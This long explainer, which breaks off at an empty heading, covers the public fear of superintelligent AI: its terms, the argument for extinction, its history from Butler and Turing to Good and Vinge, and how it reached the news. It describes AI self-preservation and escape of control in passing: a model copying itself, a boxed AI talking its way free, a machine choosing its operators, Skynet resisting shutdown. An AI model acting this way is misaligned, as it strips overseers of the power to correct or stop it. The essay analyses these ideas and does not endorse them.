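# Public fear that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity: its origins and its framing in popular commentary

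## What exactly is the fear?

People who fear superintelligent AI predict that companies will build machines more capable than humans, that humans will lose control of them, and that everyone may die as a result. This fear reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the warning drew over 150 million views on X in two days. Researchers had argued about the danger for decades before most people heard of it, and newspapers now use the vocabulary they developed, often loosely.

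### The vocabulary

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, uses nearly the same definition: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only has to match humans across such tasks. The term may also confuse American readers because in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order kept the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations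 or decisions for objectives that humans set. That includes a program that recommends films, so the phrase in a US government document doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and a misaligned system is one that pursues something else. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down important AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

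The popular fear is of a system that is both misaligned and out of control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI internationally, makes a useful distinction between alignment and control, which people often treat as one problem. People can limit the damage from a misaligned system if they can still correct it, and a system that nobody can correct may go on treating people well if it happens to be aligned.

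Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which builds better AI in turn. It worries people because it could shorten the time between a system that humans can supervise and one they can't. Giella quotes a written warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of the process if nothing constrains it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Headlines tend to leave out the second possibility, and writers define it differently. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, includes a collapse of modern civilisation without requiring that it be permanent.

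P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, because there are none. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, although they circulate as if they did. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei's figure could include many outcomes in which people survive, so it doesn't follow that he thinks extinction more likely than Hinton does. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts p(doom) below the odds of an asteroid strike, according to the magazine New Humanist.

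Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as opposed to harm from AI acting on its own. Immediate harms are the damage AI does now or soon, such as job loss, scams, misinformation and discrimination. The categories overlap, since a scam written with a chatbot belongs in both. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common it is.

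Misuse can also cause harm on a very large scale. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study, describes two routes to extinction that researchers usually discuss. In one, the damage comes from accidents or from malicious people, who might, for example, use AI to create a highly lethal pathogen. In the other, AI systems adopt goals that clash with human interests. The literature covers this second route more, and it is also the subject of the popular argument.

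### The argument in four premises

The best-known popular version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had earlier given a more cautious one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022): AI agents could one day hold a great deal of power, and those with badly chosen goals "might have default incentives to disempower humans". In outline, the argument goes like this:

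1. People can build machines more capable than themselves.
2. Those machines may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People could not stop them.
4. The result could be human extinction.

Those who think people can build such machines point to what the companies are trying to do. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) opens with the leading companies' stated goal of building AI general enough to do anything a human can. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". These ambitions don't show that such machines can be built. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, who agrees with about half of the book, expects present efforts to produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects and far from it in general. The reviewer also says that models keep improving on every measure anyone has.

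The argument about unintended goals starts with how companies make these systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that training begins with billions of random numbers, the model's weights. An automated procedure then adjusts each weight billions of times, according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely. The resulting system works, but engineers can't tell from the weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who looked for energy-rich food but produced creatures who like sweetness and went on to invent sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it.

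Bengio and colleagues describe a small laboratory case of the same problem. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent, though still competent, ignored it and went to the old spot because it had learned the wrong goal.

Some doubters deny that a capable machine must want anything. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book it reviews never establishes this. However, a reposted version of the review opens with an Anthropic experiment that points the other way. Models had to grade transcripts. When the instructions warned that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When positive grades brought the punishment instead, the share fell to 3%. If this is a preference, it is a rather kind one and far from a plan for the world, but nobody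 had asked the models for it.

Arguments that people could not stop such a machine mostly rely on comparisons. A chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish, a strong chess program, without knowing which moves it will play. The reviewer in The Argument, a parent, prefers the example of five-year-olds who plan to steal cookies but can't tell which clues will give them away. Philosophers add that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because the goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. A doubter denies that humans would be so helpless and expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

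Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* raises a different objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares assume their conclusion in their definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit. If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including outwitting guards, then "people could not stop it" is close to true by definition. The argument then depends mainly on whether anyone can build such a system and what goals it would have.

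The machine wouldn't have to hate people to wipe them out. In the book's comparison, as AI Frontiers describes it, most people bear orangutans no ill will but destroy their forests because they want the land. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the general worry about self-improving AI but denies that losing control means dying, and asks why a machine with so many options would choose extermination. Even if it saw humans as a threat, it could negotiate, manipulate people, make itself indispensable, or leave for the rest of the Solar System. This argument works well against stories in which the machine strikes first in self-defence, but less well against the orangutan comparison, where nobody chooses extermination and the deaths are a by-product.

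Some doubters go further and argue that superintelligence is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the chains of reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found five speakers who made this argument, citing nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change as the dangers it would protect against.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so a doubter has to reject only one, and doubters can disagree about which. One might think superintelligence is impossible, while another thinks it would be benign. The book also relies on two claims that, according to the reviewer in The Argument, it barely defends: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

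How strongly people hold each premise also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain at every step, whereas Carlsmith writes "might". Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, has a p(doom) of about 6% (0.5⁴). That is far from the certainty of "everyone dies", but hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with a 6% chance of crashing.

### Being replaced, being ruled and being killed

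A single sentence in the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence, losses of freedom, dignity and control, and human extinction. Commentary also constantly groups these outcomes together. They are at least three separate fears, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who fear being replaced worry that machines will take over their work or whatever else gives their lives purpose. This could happen without superintelligence or misalignment, since the machine may be doing exactly what an employer wants. The evidence so far is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. They also cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

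"Replace" can also refer to humanity as a whole. The reviewer in The Argument writes that some people at AI companies truly believe replacing humans with "superior" AIs would be good, and *Why They Disagree* includes the view that future generations could be people, machines or hybrids of the two. So "AI will replace us" can mean that people will lose their jobs or that humanity will end, and it isn't always clear which one a speaker means.

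The fear of being ruled is that people might be alive, even comfortable, but have no say in anything important. Writers on the subject usually call this disempowerment; Wang's word was "handover". It could happen without anything like a coup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes, among the ways to lose control, slow changes in which AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), an irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction, but might instead mean the permanent "complete marginalization of humanity". By the usual definition, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

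The fear can also be of the people who control AI. According to New Humanist, Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind in 2016 of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and warned that it could create an AI dictatorship. It's unclear from the phrase whether the dictator would be the machine or the person who owns it. An AI that faithfully served a human dictator would be aligned, at least with the dictator, so better alignment would not address the fear of its owner.

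On the fear of being killed, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which all or almost all humans die. It sorts them into five groups, four in which a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing, and a fifth in which nobody does. The machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which destroys humanity as a side effect of doing something else, arguably belongs in the fifth group.

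People can fear being ruled by a superintelligence and being killed by it to different degrees. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's post, wrote that without more robust alignment he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently. He added, "If that happens then most people could die." Axios quotes both sentences. Christiano expects the loss of control if alignment doesn't become more robust, but he treats mass death only as a possible result. Shortening this to "AI will kill everyone" drops the conditions and changes "most people" to everyone.

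### What a frame is

Which of these fears a reader comes away with depends partly on the frame, meaning the choice of what a story is about, who is to blame and what should be done. Suppose a company tests a new AI model, the model tries to copy itself to another computer, and engineers stop it. One editor might run the headline "AI tries to escape its makers", and another "Safety test stops AI from copying itself". Both fit the facts. The first headline makes the story about a dangerous machine, so the blame falls on the people who built it and the natural remedy is to stop building. The second makes it about a precaution that worked, so nobody is to blame and the remedy is more testing.

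People can also interpret the same number differently. Axios observes that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it much as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The wording of a question also frames the fear. On 27 September 2026, CBS News showed American television viewers *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* The title mentions only killing, so someone could confidently answer no and still expect AI to replace or rule humanity.

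## How old is the fear, and how much of it comes from fiction?

The fear that machines will take over from humanity is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. Writers added its main elements one at a time between 1863 and 2000, and novelists and playwrights thought of several before any scientist did. But the evidence that people are afraid because of stories and films is weaker than commentators tend to assume.

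### Successors and servants

In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper printed a letter signed "Cellarius", written by Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman. Popova's essay *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from the letter's heading, quotes much of it. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied the theory to machines. He argued that they were improving far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He wrote that in the course of ages humans would find themselves the inferior race.

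Butler expected machines to keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, rather than kill them. He thought people would probably be better off that way, since the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, it only proved they were already slaves.

Nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon*, Butler described a country whose people had done it, persuaded by an argument about speed. One character says he fears none of the existing machines, only the "extraordinary rapidity" with which they are turning into something else, and he wants people to stop the process while they still can. Some people now argue for a pause in AI development on the same grounds, that present systems may be harmless but it will be too late to act once they aren't.

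It isn't clear how much of this Butler meant. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, takes *Erewhon* as ridicule of people who opposed machines, while other readers think it mocks Darwin. A satire can still contain a good argument, and later writers took Butler's at face value.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, robots grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race, except for one survivor, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, credits the play with the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for a forced labourer, and notes that Čapek's robots were artificial biological creatures.

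Čapek's robots are workers who revolt, and audiences could easily understand their motive. Butler's machines have no grievance and prevail because they keep improving and people can't do without them. The modern argument is closer to Butler in this respect, since it doesn't depend on machines hating anyone. But its ending, in which the machines wipe out humanity, comes from Čapek.

### Was Turing joking?

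The first electronic computers became public knowledge just after the Second World War, and newspapers soon published frightening stories about them. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a post by Proudfoot for Oxford University Press, collects some of the coverage. In a 1946 speech that helped to set off the excitement, Lord Mountbatten promised that such machines would one day play "a rather mediocre game of chess". Newspapers warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". When the public saw a pilot model of the ACE, a computer designed by Alan Turing, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

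Turing discussed the subject in two radio talks in 1951. "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do," he said in the first, "and then where should we be?" He said people might keep the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, but even then they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He saw a similar danger and humiliation in the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity. In the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he questioned the common claim that nobody can make a machine to think for them. He argued that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip human powers. The machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

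Writers on AI risk often list these talks among the early warnings. Proudfoot, a philosopher, thinks Turing was making fun of the alarm around him. On this reading, Turing mentions *Erewhon*, a satire, to signal that he is being ironic, and the pigs and rats are a joke about people who panic. Proudfoot allows that the mockery had "a serious edge". Turing's biographer Jack Copeland went further in 2004 and called the passages "comic-strip stuff".

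*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the full passages at length, and they don't fit this reading very well. The pigs and rats are in one talk and *Erewhon* is in the other, so the novel can hardly be a signal about how to take the animals. More importantly, Turing was contrasting the rats with machines. People have lived with rats for so long without their getting much cleverer, he explained, that nobody worries about that theoretical possibility any more. "But this new danger is much closer," he said of machines. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and it was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

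Proudfoot has better evidence in the jokes Turing made elsewhere. In 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he answered what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines can't do it. He plainly found this objection funny, but he was laughing at people who refused to believe in intelligent machines because they disliked the idea, not at people who believed in them and were afraid.

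Gonçalves offers a third interpretation, that Turing aimed his irony at intellectuals, who had the most to lose if thinking became mechanical work. On this view, Turing meant the prediction and rather looked forward to it, because he hoped intelligent machines would spread power more widely. This interpretation explains more of the evidence than either of the others. It fits Turing's remark in the second talk that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and a similar passage in a 1948 report. The claim about spreading power is more speculative, since Gonçalves reconstructs it from hints.

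Turing did predict in his talks that machines would take control, as people now say he did, but he didn't call for action or say that anyone would die. In 1952 he said that it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass his own test for thinking. Journalists who quote only the sentence about machines taking control, as Information Age did in *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, make him sound much more worried than he was.

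### The wrong purpose and the runaway machine

Norbert Wiener, on the other hand, was certainly warning people. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He lectured to American scientists in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published the text the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with Butler's prediction, which he said people had dismissed because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers haven't put in. His counterexample was IBM's checkers (draughts) programs, which learned from the record of earlier games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

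The danger Wiener described requires only that machines be faster than people, not cleverer. In one of his examples, a driver who understands what the car is doing only after it hits a wall isn't in control of it, even if the brakes work. In another, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and the owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

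Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was describing the alignment problem decades before the term existed. He also thought that trying to keep clever machines obedient was self-contradictory, as slavery is. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience.

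Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces newspaper clippings from the time, including the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", and reports that the coverage treated Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler. IBM's Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces nothing that nobody has put in. His reply works well against Čapek's robots, which rebel because they want to, but it is weak against the bottle factory, which has no will and causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner told it to do.

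Freethink also says that Wiener's prophecies, like Butler's, didn't come true. But neither man said when machines would become dominant, so it is hard to call them wrong. The missing date also weakens their predictions, because there is little reason to believe a prediction that can never fail.

Wiener described machines that learn, but not machines that design other machines. The idea that they could do so came mainly from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park. John von Neumann had said in 1949 lectures that, above a certain level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Good applied this to intelligence. In 1959, as quoted in the timeline, he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one. The resulting explosion would lead either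 to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. This seems to be the earliest clear statement of recursive self-improvement as a threat to human survival.

Good kept returning to the idea. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one that would replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

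"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", I. J. Good's widely quoted 1965 paper, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

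As Gizmodo points out, people who quote the passage usually leave out this proviso. They also leave out the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1965, Good wanted the machine built soon. His proviso is also odd, because if people need the machine to tell them how to control it, they have to get a docile one before they know how to make it docile.

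By 1970 he was less sure of the off switch that Turing had mentioned. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He suggested that someone start an association to study the problem, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

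*Should we be afraid of AI?*, an essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, dates the whole fear to I. J. Good in the 1960s. People feared machines taking over about a century earlier, but the date is about right for the argument that AI could suddenly improve beyond its makers' control.

### Skynet, the singularity and Bill Joy

Novelists had already used most of the ideas in *The Terminator* before it came out in 1984. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of them takes control of the planet. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads from computer to computer, improves itself, and fakes its own death to gather strength in secret. The timeline omits *The Terminator*. When a reader objected that it is the film most people think of, the timeline's compiler asked which important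 new idea it had contributed, and nobody could name one.

The films contributed a story that almost everyone knows. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. This part of the plot resembles the argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. Wiener and Good described nothing like the rest of the story, in which metal skeletons hunt the survivors and a human resistance has a decent chance of winning.

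In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, called the idea the "technological singularity" and predicted that minds greater than human ones would be created within thirty years. *The Coming Technological Singularity* cites both von Neumann and Good. Von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, but he seemed to mean ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered the creation of greater-than-human minds essential to the singularity.

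Vinge also argued that locking up such a mind wouldn't work. He compared it to a person confined to a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge's machine could escape by outthinking its guards, without bribing them as Good's had. His argument assumes that the machine can talk to people who may act on what it tells them. A machine that nobody listened to would be safer but useless.

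Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these worries to the technology industry itself. In 2000 he argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up some lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In her post for Oxford University Press, Proudfoot cites Joy's phrase "the further perfection of extreme evil" as an example of overheated talk about AI. In Joy's essay, though, the evil is chiefly the destructive power that the new technologies would give to extreme individuals, so Joy was warning about misuse at least as much as about machines with aims of their own. He proposed a milder form of Butler's remedy, which was to stop before it was too late, and his proposal was harder to dismiss because he had made his fortune in computers.

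### Does fiction cause the fear?

Some of these ideas appeared in fiction first. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), for example, machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they lobotomise anyone who resists. Wiener didn't publish his account in *Science* of machines that follow orders too literally until 1960. But researchers also influenced fiction. Good, the mathematician who described the intelligence explosion, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features one of the best-known murderous computers in cinema. Still, the appearance of an idea in a novel doesn't show that novels make people afraid.

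*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises the best-known survey of how the public responds to stories about AI, which Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published in 2019. They presented eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, to a representative sample of about a thousand people in the UK. Most of the narratives made people anxious, including some of the hopeful ones. Excitement outweighed concern for only two, one of which was the idea that AI will make life easier. Respondents also felt they had little power over AI and thought governments and companies would develop it as they liked. About half could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots.

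The survey recorded how people felt about these stories when presented with them, but not where those feelings came from. The quarter of respondents who thought of robots may have got the idea from films, but perhaps also from car factories or robot vacuum cleaners.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics who work on AI and its future, in fields from computing to literature, for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The interviewees blamed science fiction, the media and technology companies for swinging between promises of salvation and threats of doom. They named *The Terminator* more often than any other example, followed by HAL, the computer in *2001*. One wondered how people would feel about AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E*, in which a small robot cleans up a planet that humans have ruined.

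This is good evidence of what experts believe about the public but, as Chubb and her co-authors say, only indirect evidence about the public itself. Almost all the interviewees also thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, so they naturally looked there for the source of the fear. They gave their opinions in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. One dismissed talk of AI replacing humans as "absolute nonsense", which fewer experts would say so confidently today.

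The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) make the most developed criticism of the Skynet fear in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They accept that superintelligence is possible and may even be close, but they object to how people decide what to worry about. They borrow the word "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers credit them with superhuman powers, and apply it to threats. Conservationists face the same problem, since the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered. Skynet is charismatic in the way the tiger is, while climate change, which rich people experience mostly as bad weather and bumpy flights, is much less so.

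They argue that charisma matters because people have what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. They distinguish between intrinsic causes of a change in worry, which bring new evidence about the danger, and extrinsic causes, which don't. A scientific paper showing that a deadly fungus had begun to infect mammals would be an intrinsic cause, while a well-acted television series about the same fungus would be an extrinsic one. They count the arrival of ChatGPT as an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, and conjecture that films account for part of the increase beyond that.

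This distinction is useful, and anyone can apply it to their own fears. But Agar and Vilaça offer no data on how much of the worry comes from films, and they expressly decline to estimate how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is. Without such an estimate, nobody can say that people worry about it too much. A film might bring worry closer to the right level. They concede this for climate change, where *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) drew attention to a real problem despite its scientifically absurd plot. If superintelligence is dangerous, *The Terminator* may have done the same.

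Evidence that links fear of AI to fiction may not show that the fiction caused the fear. If a survey found more fear of AI among people who had seen *The Terminator*, the film might have frightened them. But it could equally be that anxious people like frightening films, or that people interested in technology both watch more science fiction and read more about AI. Someone who became worried after reading about laboratory experiments may also mention Skynet, the AI in the film, simply because it is a familiar way to describe the fear.

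An experiment could do better by showing the film to a random half of a group and then comparing the two halves, but it would mostly measure their mood that evening. Measuring the effect of growing up with forty years of films would be far harder, because there is no comparable group of people who grew up without them.

Comparing countries might help show how much of the fear comes from fiction. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which Americans, Canadians and Australians were mainly worried about AI, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. One academic in the interview study would attribute such differences to stories, and said that people in Japan don't share the Western fear of robots. Agar and Vilaça, however, complain that Hollywood's stories have become the whole world's stories. If they are right, countries with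 much the same films have quite different levels of fear, and something else, such as how people expect economic change to affect them, must explain a good part of the difference.

The dates also count against films as a simple explanation for the fear. Newspapers were predicting extinction by electronic brain in the 1940s, decades before *The Terminator*. The film was then famous for almost forty years before AI extinction became a mass concern, and that change followed the arrival of AI systems that people could use themselves. This pattern is what one would expect if films shaped how people imagine the danger more than whether they believe in it.

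### Monsters and the end of the world

Even if the fear came entirely from films, the danger could still be real. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and three decades later real ones destroyed two cities. Wiener likewise used stories about magic to warn of real dangers. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and it nearly drowns him. In another, a monkey's paw grants a father's wish for £200 as compensation for his son's death. In both stories, the magic does exactly what someone asked. Wiener argued that people should expect similar disasters in the real world wherever they give a purpose to something that they can't stop in time and haven't fully told what they want.

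Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room. People panic about monsters that might be there, when they could turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. Someone who fears superintelligence can accept this advice. Turning on the light means examining how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, and the history of monster stories doesn't help either side do that.

Fiction gives sceptics one good argument. Someone who fears AI only because of a film has no reason to fear it, and a million such people are no better evidence than one. Films also mislead people about the details. The machine hates humans because the story needs a villain, and the humans get to fight back because it needs a plot. One of the interviewed academics suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in any such story to see whether it still makes sense. Skynet mostly doesn't, but Wiener's bottle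 factory easily does. Films can also lower the fear, because someone who hears a careful argument about loss of control may think of Arnold Schwarzenegger and stop listening.

Some scholars trace the fear to religion instead. Christian apocalypses promise that God will end the present world, defeat the oppressors and raise the righteous in perfect new bodies. Predictions about AI often have a similar form, in which a machine takes God's place and a sudden break in history leads to either paradise or destruction. Good's choice between Utopia and extermination fits this form, as do the hopes of people who expect AI to abolish death. Religion was already part of the argument in 1949, when a Benedictine monk wrote to *The Times* to urge responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing.

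The comparison with religious apocalypse may help explain why the story of superintelligent AI has such a hold on people, and why some of them talk about it like converts. It fits the hopeful predictions better than the fearful ones, because in a religious apocalypse some people are saved, whereas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nobody is. The comparison can't settle whether a prediction is true, since warnings of nuclear war also have an apocalyptic form and are about weapons that exist.

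## How did the warning become front-page news?

For about fifty years after Good described the intelligence explosion, the people who took the idea seriously mostly talked to each other, in small journals, on mailing lists and later on blogs. Between 2014 and 2026, largely the same argument reached the front pages, made first by philosophers, then by celebrities and then by the heads of AI companies. A junior employee whom almost nobody had heard of eventually reached the largest audience.

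### Hawking, Musk and a film with Johnny Depp

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. It is a dense book about how machines might become more intelligent than people, how quickly this could happen, and why most goals people could give them would turn out badly. It still became a bestseller, and it gave people outside the field a respectable book to cite.

Newspaper readers had met the argument a couple of months earlier, in an article for The Independent by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two more physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They asked whether people would just tell aliens to call when they got here if the aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades. The occasion for the article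 was *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind ends up in a computer, and the four scientists told readers not to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

Hawking got the headlines, although Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI. That August, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Many AI researchers were unimpressed, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A newspaper reader in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that famous people feared AI but most of the people building it did not.

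Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, partly because he feared superintelligent AI and didn't trust Google with the technology. Some of OpenAI's staff quit and started Anthropic in 2021. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that Anthropic has pitched itself ever since as the more safety-minded company. Both companies that Coxon accused in 2026 therefore exist partly because their founders were afraid of superintelligence.

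### The builders sign

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let ordinary people try a capable AI system. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the companies did not pause their training.

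Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. A week later he wrote in TIME that if people built superintelligence under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". At a White House briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter read out the line about everyone dying, and people laughed.

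The warning was harder to dismiss when it came from Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the work that modern AI rests on. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and told The New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement whose signers wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement was so short that it gave them little to disagree about, and Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

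After that, people could no longer say, as they had in 2015, that those who built AI weren't worried about it. But the statement raised the awkward question of why its signers were building something they thought might kill everyone. It also reached governments. The president of the European Commission read the sentence aloud in her annual address in September 2023, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park that November to discuss the risks.

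### Two quiet years and a summer of accidents

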